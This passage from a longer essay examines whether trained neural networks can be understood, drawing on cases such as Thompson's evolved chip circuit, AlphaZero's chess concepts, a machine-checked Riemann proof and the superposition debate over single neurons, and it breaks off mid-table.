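Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, assert that almost all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. The practical reason they give is the number of weights and connections. Their reasons for opacity in principle include that the underlying mathematics may not be known yet, that people may not be able to identify what the layers mean, and that training sets part of the program without human oversight. But mathematics that nobody knows yet is a temporary obstacle, and people worked out what the weights of the modular-addition network do even though training set them without human oversight.

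People can understand a process without tracing every step, as they understand a pocket calculator without following its transistors. A large model is therefore not unintelligible just because nobody can trace it by hand. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token needs about a trillion multiplications per token, which would take a person doing one per second over 30,000 years.

To show that a process is impossible to understand, someone would have to rule out every description that a person could learn and use. Counting proves that some rules for turning inputs into outputs have no short exact description. If 20 switches control a lamp, they have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings, which allows 2^1,048,576 possible rules for when the lamp is on. Fewer than 2^1,000,000 descriptions are shorter than a million bits, so only a minute fraction of the rules can have one. The rest need at least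 a million bits, nearly as many as the 1,048,576 it takes to list whether the lamp is on at each setting.

Trained networks are not random picks from such a collection, though. A network that does well on new inputs has captured some regularity, and regularities allow shorter descriptions, although perhaps not short enough for people to follow. It is also very hard to prove that a particular mapping has no short description. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that every consistent formal system of the usual kind has a limit L such that the system can't prove that any specific string of symbols needs a program longer than L. For the standard axioms of mathematics, L is tiny compared with the size of a large network. This limit doesn't apply to descriptions that people must be able to use within a lifetime, because one could in principle test them all, but there are far too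 many to try. All of this concerns exact descriptions, and a useful explanation can be approximate.

A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its computation, so the halting problem, which Creel mentions, is not an obstacle to understanding it. The halting problem is the undecidability result that no general method can tell for every program whether it will ever finish.

A better argument for impossibility concerns concepts rather than length. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, discusses Humphreys's later idea of "representational opacity". On this view, a deep network builds its own implicit representations, spread over many units, and scientists may be unable to translate them into the terms of their field. Ratti thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic about science as a whole, because scientists keep control over other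 parts of the process. Humphreys's argument could still be right for some networks, but the circles in the modular-addition network were also spread over many neurons, and researchers were able to translate them into school mathematics. Nobody has yet shown that any large model lacks such a translation, though repeated failure by capable researchers with good tools would be some evidence of it.

### Weather forecasts and a mapped worm

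A conventional weather simulation divides the atmosphere into a grid and repeatedly applies the equations of physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, scientists sometimes use such step-by-step methods because they can't solve the continuous equations directly. Nobody can follow all the steps of one forecast, so the simulation is opaque by Humphreys's definition. But people chose the equations and know what each variable stands for.

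People can understand the parts of a system without understanding the whole. Creel describes how modellers build climate simulations out of many smaller models and add local fixes, or "kludges", that have no theoretical justification and exist only to make the program work. Doboszewski and Elder cite Eric Winsberg's conclusion that modellers do not always know which features account for a climate model's successes and failures.

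Neural networks can now produce similar forecasts by a very different process. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning* describes a system from 2021 that used 32 networks to predict four variables, such as temperature, across the globe. It was only slightly less accurate than a leading conventional model, although its makers had used almost no scientific knowledge of the weather. Later networks beat conventional models. People did not assign meanings to the internal variables of these networks, so a researcher starts without even knowing what the parts represent. A test based only on whether people can follow the steps would put both kinds of forecaster in the same category. Creel's and Boge's distinctions separate them better because they are based on what people know about the procedure.

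The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* seems to be an example of a system that people can inspect without understanding. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of an adult hermaphrodite, reconstructed from electron microscope images. Biologists can explain some of the circuits, such as the one that makes the worm back away from a touch, but they could not work out the animal's behaviour in general from the map.

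However, "fully mapped" is misleading, because a wiring map shows which neurons touch but does not by itself show how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. The 1986 map is like a diagram of an artificial network without the weights. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals differed from what models based on the wiring predicted, partly because some travelled chemically, outside the mapped connections. The worm is therefore hard to understand mostly because researchers lack some of the information they need, and those who study artificial networks have better access. The worm also suggests that a small system is not necessarily easy to understand, although a living neuron does far more than add up its inputs.

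### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians met a similar problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check more than a thousand cases. Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, asked whether something counts as a proof if no mathematician can survey it, meaning read it through and see that the conclusion follows. For the computer's part, mathematicians knew only that a machine had run and found no exceptions, which he compared to the result of an experiment. He argued that if they accept the theorem, they have changed what they mean by proof.

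Tymoczko imagined a community of mathematicians on Mars that includes a genius called Simon. Simon proves his results normally at first, but later just reports that he has checked them, and eventually "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, and that the difference is the evidence that computers are reliable. Humphreys regrets that the question of whether computer-assisted mathematics involved a different sense of proof distracted early discussions. His regret seems justified for the study of opacity, since people can have excellent reasons to believe a theorem without understanding why it is true.

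The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a far more extreme example. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, and released it on 20 November 2026. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks.

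At five seconds a line, one person would need about 12 years of full-time work to read it. That is impractical but possible, and a team could do it much faster. Someone who read it all might still not understand it, for the reason Creel gives.

Nobody needs to read the whole proof to believe the result. Lean has a small core program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A sceptic has to trust that program and the machine it runs on, and has to check that the final statement, which is short enough for people to survey, really expresses the Riemann hypothesis. They don't have to trust Claude. The process by which Claude found the proof can remain completely opaque without making the proof any less certain. Most outputs of a language model come with no such check.

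A version with 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports computer checks that confirmed it. Reading this version at the same speed would take less than three weeks, though each line may be harder to read because a line of Lean can call an automatic procedure that fills in many steps. The first version did not show that the proof was permanently beyond human reading, since the shorter one appeared within a week.

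Whether the proof is opaque depends on what one wants from it. If one wants to know whether the hypothesis is true, the relevant elements are the statement and the checks, which people know. Understanding why it is true requires the mathematical ideas, and Alpöge presumably knew at least some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

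### Understanding the world with an opaque model

Scientists often want to understand the phenomenon a model represents more than the model itself. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the phenomenon is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to it. She argues that a model's complexity and opacity do not in themselves prevent this understanding.

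In a very simple model, the economist Thomas Schelling put two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other type. After enough moves, the board was segregated. This shows that mild preferences could produce segregated neighbourhoods. To learn whether they actually do, researchers needed evidence about real cities, and limited evidence arrived years later. Knowing each coin's route, or the programming language of a computer version, would not have helped them answer that question.

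Sullivan applies the same reasoning to Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the medical records of over 700,000 people. Its makers tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, and it improved predictive accuracy by 15%. One of them admitted that they did not know how it worked. Sullivan argues that people can still use it to explain how a single model can predict many diseases. They can't use it to explain why a particular patient developed schizophrenia, but she attributes this to the missing link, since nobody has shown that the patterns it uses make the difference to who develops the disease, rather than standing in for something else that does.

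She does accept that Schelling's model would explain very little if people knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out. She thinks deep networks are not that opaque, because their makers know how they trained them and can use indirect methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. Søgaard, however, cites research suggesting that existing saliency methods are unreliable.

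According to Beisbart's reply, to understand why something happens, a person needs a correct explanation, has to accept it with good reason, and must be able to draw conclusions from it. A forecaster who trusts a network's prediction of a thunderstorm learns that there will be a storm. To learn why from the network alone, the forecaster would need it to contain an explanation. Scientists typically don't know whether it does, so they can't accept any explanation it contains or reason with it. Beisbart agrees that scientists can gain understanding when they use a network as one tool in a longer investigation, so part of the disagreement is about what "providing understanding" means.

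Beisbart seems to be right on the remaining disagreement. Opacity can block understanding by making it harder to establish the link between a model and the world. Schelling's model lacked only that link, because everyone could see the cause it proposed and test it. With Deep Patient, researchers don't know which cause to test. They need to know something about what the network has learned before they can gather evidence that it matches the world.

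Scientists can sometimes get around this by using knowledge from other sources. Doboszewski and Elder discuss Meskhidze's argument that machine learning gives cosmologists understanding when they use it alongside simulations that already contain the relevant physics. They also argue that astronomers can rely on an opaque method for imaging black holes if other methods independently check the results.

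## Why training toward a goal does not produce a readable process

Nanda and colleagues found a short description of their modular-addition network, but nothing in its training had rewarded the network for having one. A general argument says that people should expect this of systems trained toward a goal:

1. The objective scores the system's outputs, not the route that produces them.
2. Many routes earn the same score, and few of them are readable.
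3. The search for a good route is not limited to designs that people would think of.
4. Varied inputs reward combining many weak clues whose meaning depends on context, and such combinations have no short summary.

The conclusion is that nobody should expect a readable process by default. A process is "readable" if a skilled person with full access and a reasonable amount of time could understand it. All four premises are plausible, but each faces a good objection, and together the objections limit what the argument can prove.

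### An objective that scores only outputs

In the staircase network, the two neurons affected the error only through the output. Two networks that give the same outputs on every training example therefore have the same error, even if one is much easier to follow than the other.

The process a network uses matters indirectly, because a network that has only memorised its training examples fails on new ones. But this rules out only memorising, and many processes that people cannot follow also work on new inputs.

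A more serious objection is that developers can change what training rewards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. Their sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000, so each neuron had just a few connections.

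They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without its performance dropping below a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

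Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and very long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. This is a good test of intelligibility because the researchers used their description of the circuit to predict a mistake in new cases.

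Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. Keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights also remained difficult. The researchers explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

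Ordinary training toward a goal does not produce a readable process, but developers can choose to train differently. Even then, they constrain the number of connections, which is only a stand-in for readability.

### Many routes to the same score

The staircase lamp from earlier, which is on when exactly one switch is up, shows how easily routes multiply. The original network counted the switches. Another network could do this instead:

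h₁ = ReLU(a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

output = h₁ + h₂

Here the first neuron is active when only switch a is up, and the second when only switch b is up. Both networks are right for all four settings and easy to read. But a network with four neurons could contain both of them and add 37% of one answer to 63% of the other. That network would also be right every time, as would one that used any other split adding up to 100%. There are infinitely many of these blends, and the objective does not favor the pure versions over them.

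However, the two pure versions would behave differently if the switches were dimmers. With both set halfway, the original network would output 1 and the new one would output 0. Training examples with switches only fully up or fully down can't reveal this difference. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem: two internal representations can match on the observed outputs but behave differently when someone intervenes.

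*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and computes its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. An algorithm made random changes to the chosen networks, sometimes adding neurons. Nobody had set out to breed a skull. The researchers gave the other network the same layout and random starting weights, then trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture.

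The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but by very different processes. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the other network, the two halves don't match until the final layer, and changing any one weight only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of process "fractured" because it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because those pieces interfere with features they shouldn't affect.

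The researchers also checked whether the second network's order lay in combinations of neurons, and still found disorder. The comparison proves that the same mapping can be computed in an orderly way or a disorderly one. It is weaker evidence that fixed objectives cause the disorder, because Picbreeder also had people choose at every step and grew its networks from small ones. Each network also draws only one picture, which is far from what a language model does.

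Counting routes can also be misleading. The neurons in a layer of 100 can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ orders that all compute the same thing, and no one would call these different routes. More importantly, training tends to find simple rules rather than picking at random from all the routes that score well. Researchers call this simplicity bias.

A single neuron can show one source of this bias. Suppose it takes the two switches as inputs and turns the lamp on whenever their weighted sum plus a constant is above zero. If the two weights and the constant are random draws from the same bell curve, centred on zero, the neuron follows either "always on" or "always off" about 55% of the time, although there are 16 possible rules for a lamp with two switches. It never follows the staircase rule, which needs more than one neuron of this kind. Researchers have found similar tendencies in larger networks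 and in the solutions that gradient descent reaches.

Simplicity bias weakens the argument, because the routes training finds could be more readable than most routes that would work. But a bias towards simple mappings does not by itself favor simple routes. The two skull networks, for example, produce the same mapping by different routes. What is simple for a network may also be unfamiliar to people, as the waves in the modular-addition network were.

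### A circuit that nobody would have designed

Engineers limit themselves to designs they can understand, but an automatic search doesn't have to. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Thompson ran such a search on a real chip made of small logic cells that software can reconfigure. He used a 10-by-10 corner of cells, each wired only to its neighbours. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided none, and each cell responds in less than a 20,000th of one cycle of even the faster tone.

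His search was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each a complete set of instructions for the 100 cells. A computer loaded every string onto the chip and scored the resulting circuit. It kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 new ones, mostly from high scorers, by combining pairs and flipping two or three bits at random. Then it repeated the process. The score was:

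fitness = (1/10) × |k₁ × (sum of 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of 10 kHz readings)|

Each reading is the output voltage added up over a half-second burst of one tone, with five bursts of each tone. The constants k₁ and k₂ ensure that a circuit gets no credit for copying its input to its output. The formula does not measure anything inside the circuit.

The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. By generation 2,550 the circuit partly worked, but Thompson thought its waveforms would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last unwanted spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and he chose the best circuit of generation 5,000 to analyze. The run took two to three weeks.

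To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 were needed, and some of those had no connected path through which they could affect the output. Fixing one of them severely disrupted the circuit, even though its value was not routed anywhere. Thompson thought these cells probably influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C it had experienced during evolution, but faltered when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the final population to another corner of the same chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score.

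A human designer would have broken the problem into parts, restricted how the parts could affect each other, and built larger parts out of smaller ones in the same way. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) had already described such restrictions as simplifications that make design manageable for people. The genetic algorithm didn't need them, so it could use any physical effect that raised the score.

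Unlike the parts of Thompson's circuit, neurons in a network running as software can't influence one another through stray electricity, and all their interactions go through numbers that researchers can read. In both cases, though, no rule requires each part to have one job or parts to interact in only a few ways. Both searches have limits, but these have little to do with readability. For example, Thompson's earlier attempts failed because the score registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so the search had no series of small improvements to follow.

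### Why developers cannot foresee what training will find

Gradient descent is much less random than Thompson's search, and its rule for changing weights is completely explicit, but developers usually can't predict what it will produce. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) use "learning opacity" to mean that people don't understand how a network's weights change during training, or the large-scale effects of those changes, such as grokking. They attribute this opacity to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems.

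In a simple formula from population biology, x → 4x(1 − x), a small difference in the starting value can grow large. After ten repetitions, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.53, while 0.52 leads to about 0.996. For neural networks, Stein and Raidl rely on experiments in which researchers varied how they drew the random starting weights. In one, changing a single parameter of the distribution determined whether training worked at all. In another, the choice changed errors on new examples by up to 12%.

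They admit that their case depends on what counts as a small change. This seems a real weakness, because changing the spread of the distribution rescales all the starting weights at once. Drawing new weights from the same distribution would give better evidence, and AlphaZero, discussed below, provides some.

**Feedback.** Each weight's next value depends on all the others:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε × slopeᵢ(all current weights, current example)

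ε is the size of the step. Every step changes the weights, which changes the slopes for the next step. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers struggle to find a manageable theory of how realistic networks learn, and have to generalise from experiments instead. This brings the usual problems of experiments, such as vague concepts, tests designed to favour the expected result, and findings that others can't reproduce.

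The weights also depend on the training examples and the order in which the network sees them. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, researchers altered a single training image so slightly that people couldn't see the change, and the retrained network reversed its answers on 16 out of 30 test images. In other experiments, showing a network easy examples before hard ones changed how fast it learned and how well it did on new cases.

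A researcher with the code, the data and the starting weights has a perfectly accurate description of the training run and can repeat it, but still can't say in advance what it will lead to, so the opacity doesn't come from secrecy. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of it may be irreducible, because removing these three properties would change how networks learn.

Their analysis covers only feed-forward networks trained on labelled examples, and it concerns how networks learn, not what they have learned. People can understand a trained network without understanding how it learned. Researchers explained the modular-addition network, for example, before they understood its training. Learning opacity does make it hard to steer ordinary training towards a readable process, since developers can't tell which settings would lead to one.

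### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

A search that isn't limited to human designs may still arrive at them. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which Leela Chess Zero was modelled, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human ideas in its network. They trained simple probes on up to 100,000 positions to predict concepts from the network's activations, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. They tested well over 100 concepts, some taken from the handwritten evaluation in an old version of Stockfish.

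Many of the probes worked well on new positions. They did much worse on the raw board or an untrained network, so training had made the information easier to extract. Most of the concepts appeared after about 32,000 of the million training steps. McGrath and colleagues also estimated how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's predictions of who would win, and the values were close to those in chess books. Three training runs from different random starting weights gave similar results.

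The runs disagreed, however, about the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening in which Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four training runs put about 90% of their preference on one reply, and the other two put over 85% on the alternative. The difference came from the random starting point of training, which supports Stein and Raidl's claim about sensitivity better than their own examples do. It also suggests that networks converge when the rules of chess settle the matter, as they do in making a queen worth more than a pawn for anyone who plays well, but may not when two choices are equally good.

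The evidence that AlphaZero resembles human players has limits. A probe can show that the network's activations contain information about a human concept, but this does not by itself show that the network uses it. Most of the patterns researchers found in the later layers remained unexplained. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activations first became more closely related to Stockfish's measure of threats, then less so. Human concepts may describe the early stages of its computation better than the late ones.

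### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can sometimes learn the unfamiliar parts. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program for the board game Go, surprised its opponent Lee Sedol and the commentators with move 37 of their second game, but experts came to admire the move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find such ideas systematically and teach them to people.

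They treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's activations. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had considered. They then looked for a list of numbers v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that satisfied:

v · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations on the worse line)

at each step. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so v picks out something that is more strongly present when the game follows the preferred plan. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

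This produced many candidate concepts, which the researchers filtered in two ways. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating a concept, and checked whether it could learn to choose them from examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Many of the original candidates were ideas that people already knew or that applied to only one position, so this figure does not measure how much of AlphaZero is unteachable. Second, they kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct better from activations on AlphaZero's own games than from activations on human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

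Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each solved puzzles covering three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

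Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One puzzle shows what they were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Although this detour seems to waste a move, the advanced pawn weakened Black's king, and a few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

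This is promising evidence, but the study had only four players and no comparison group that studied other puzzles. Schut and colleagues mention that the second set of puzzles may have been easier and that the players may have just learned to look for strange moves. They also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

If the improvement was real, the grandmasters had learned to predict some of AlphaZero's choices, which is only part of understanding its process. They learned from examples, and the researchers found it hard to put the concepts into words. Still, at least some human players could learn a concept that no human player had used, so an unfamiliar concept is not necessarily unlearnable.

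### Many weak clues

Large and varied inputs contain many clues that are barely useful alone but powerful together. If 101 independent clues each point to the right answer 55% of the time, going with the majority gives the right answer about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such clues, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. Training therefore favors systems that use all of them. A complete explanation of one answer would have to include which way every clue pointed, because no handful of them would account for the answer.

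But the explanation in this example is long without being hard to understand, because "go with the majority" is a short description of the procedure and each clue has a fixed meaning. The process is much harder to understand when a clue's meaning depends on other clues, as it does for the switches in the staircase network. A hundred clues form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and any of these could have its own effect.

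Kumar and colleagues give an example of context interfering with a task that should not depend on it. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three out of three attempts. With three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten instead of nine every time. The researchers conclude that the model used different procedures for the two sums. That is possible, but a single procedure could have made the same mistake if it sometimes received the wrong numbers. Feucht and colleagues found that a different model, Llama, used the same neurons for several kinds of sum, which suggests a shared procedure.

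Sharing of that kind is the main reason to think that combinations of clues might have a short summary. A network with limited capacity can handle many inputs better by finding what they have in common, and a person may be able to learn that too. According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, makes a similar argument. He thinks networks may be far easier to understand than people have assumed, because researchers have been looking for human categories instead of studying the ones a network develops as it learns. The newsletter's author stresses that Cammarata may be wrong. Gao and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

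The claim about weak clues is the least secure of the four premises. There is good evidence that training rewards combining many clues, but nobody has shown whether the result can be summarised in large models. Saying that it can't be is a guess, and it would have been wrong for the tiny modular-addition network.

### How strong a conclusion follows

The argument's first premise and a single case like the skull are enough to establish that ordinary training does not guarantee a readable process. In the skull case, a network got everything right by a process that the researchers could not make sense of.

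This argument does not establish that training guarantees an unreadable process. That conclusion would require assuming that training never produces what it doesn't reward. AlphaZero is a counterexample, because it arrived at human piece values even though nothing in its objective rewarded them. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens in large models. A developer who needs a readable system has to check whether training produced one or do the extra work of training for readability.

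## Whether single neurons can be read: the dispute over superposition

The simplest way to check whether training produced a readable process would be to read the network one neuron at a time. If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, a researcher could treat the activations for an input as a list of what the network had detected in it. For several years much of the field thought this was hopeless, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing features with overlapping patterns of activation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata rejected this explanation, which he had helped to propose, and argued that most neurons in modern language models have one main function.

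### The cat-and-car neuron

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, describes one of its neurons, numbered 4e:55, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. No everyday concept covers those two things and little else, so nobody could say what the neuron was for. Olah's team also found almost no neurons in the network's last layer that were easy to interpret.

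A strange neuron might just be the result of poor training. A circuit in the same paper made superposition persuasive, because in it a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. The network had apparently separated cars from everything else and then mixed them with dogs. The researchers thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. On that reading, the mixing saved neurons and was not a failure to learn.

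This was thin evidence for such a general conclusion. Cammarata now says it was the only such circuit they showed, and the only one he ever saw. But polysemantic neurons were a real practical problem. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls them a roadblock for the original attempt to explain the network neuron by neuron.

### Five features in two neurons

Superposition also had a good theoretical argument behind it. Suppose a network has only two neurons in one layer but needs to keep track of five things: cats, cars, flutes, snow and lemons. With one neuron per thing, it could keep only two of them. Instead, it can use the two activations as coordinates on a flat sheet and give each thing its own direction. Five evenly spaced directions are 360 ÷ 5 = 72 degrees apart:

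| Feature | Direction | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| car | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| flute | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| snow | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| lemon | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 is positive for cats, cars and lemons, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic.

To read off a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers and adds the results. A picture of a cat gives a reading of 1 for cats. It also gives cos 72° = 0.31 for cars and for lemons, although neither is in the picture, and cos 144° = −0.81 for flutes and snow. The later layer can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU:

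score = ReLU(reading − 0.31)

The cat then scores 0.69 and everything else scores 0, so a single object causes no confusion at all. Two objects in one picture can cause a lot:

| In the picture | cat | car | flute | snow | lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat and car | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat and flute | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The directions for cat and flute are 144 degrees apart, so they largely cancel, and what remains points in the direction for car. The scores therefore miss both the cat and the flute and indicate a car that isn't there. Five of the ten possible pairs fail this way. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* has a similar example, in which a dog and a heart together look like an apple.

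Overlapping works well only when such pairs are rare. If each of the five things appears in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, only about one picture in 1,000 contains two or more. A network that used its neurons only for cats and cars would miss something in about 3% of pictures, so overlapping is much better. If each thing appeared in half of all pictures, over 80% of pictures would contain at least two, and overlapping would be a bad idea.

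In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks and found that they learned to use superposition when features were rare. Larger networks have far more room for it. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, where 1 is complete overlap. This doesn't prove that large networks depend on superposition, but it shows how they could benefit from it.

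If networks do depend on superposition, the contents of a single neuron are close to meaningless. A neuron shared by cats and cars could be shared by snow and cars instead, and the network would work just as well, so a researcher learns nothing from the pairing. Many researchers therefore stopped trying to read single neurons and trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to find the underlying directions. But *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapping the same model this way got different results.

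### The V shape

Cammarata had seen the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times, but he had never spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common. When he went back to them and asked, he decided almost at once that it was a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. It doesn't respond to a dobermann's face, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

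A common theme found after the fact is weak evidence, because a determined observer can find one in almost any collection. *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives the invented example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy makes. The V-shape explanation is more convincing because it covers pool tables and bullet trains, which nobody would expect of a neuron for cats and cars, and because it also predicts what the neuron should not respond to.

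Cammarata also rejects the old interpretation of the car circuit, in which the network stores the car feature among the dog neurons. A later part of the network would then have to recover the feature, and he says that nothing uses that combination of neurons. He knows of no second published example.

Cammarata's most interesting evidence comes from training InceptionV1 again. He blames the messy late layers on problems with the original architecture. When he kept the model size and training data the same but added later improvements that help deep layers learn, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition is right, a network short of neurons should use the same neuron for unrelated things. He found that the small versions instead had neurons for broader categories, such as one covering many kinds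 of car, while the large versions had separate neurons for particular cars. If other people's judgements of these neurons agree with his, this is a serious problem for superposition as an account of InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to deal with many more kinds of thing.

He proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition. In this account, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and, during training, adds patterns related to those it already detects. His example from a language model is a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

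### What the percentages count

News reports about the essay concentrated on how many neurons people can now interpret. Three figures matter most:

| Figure | Model | Unit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | The most generous measure in an automated project |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | Cammarata, using modern AI tools, judged that the neuron has one main meaning |
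| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | Preliminary audits estimated that the pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots |

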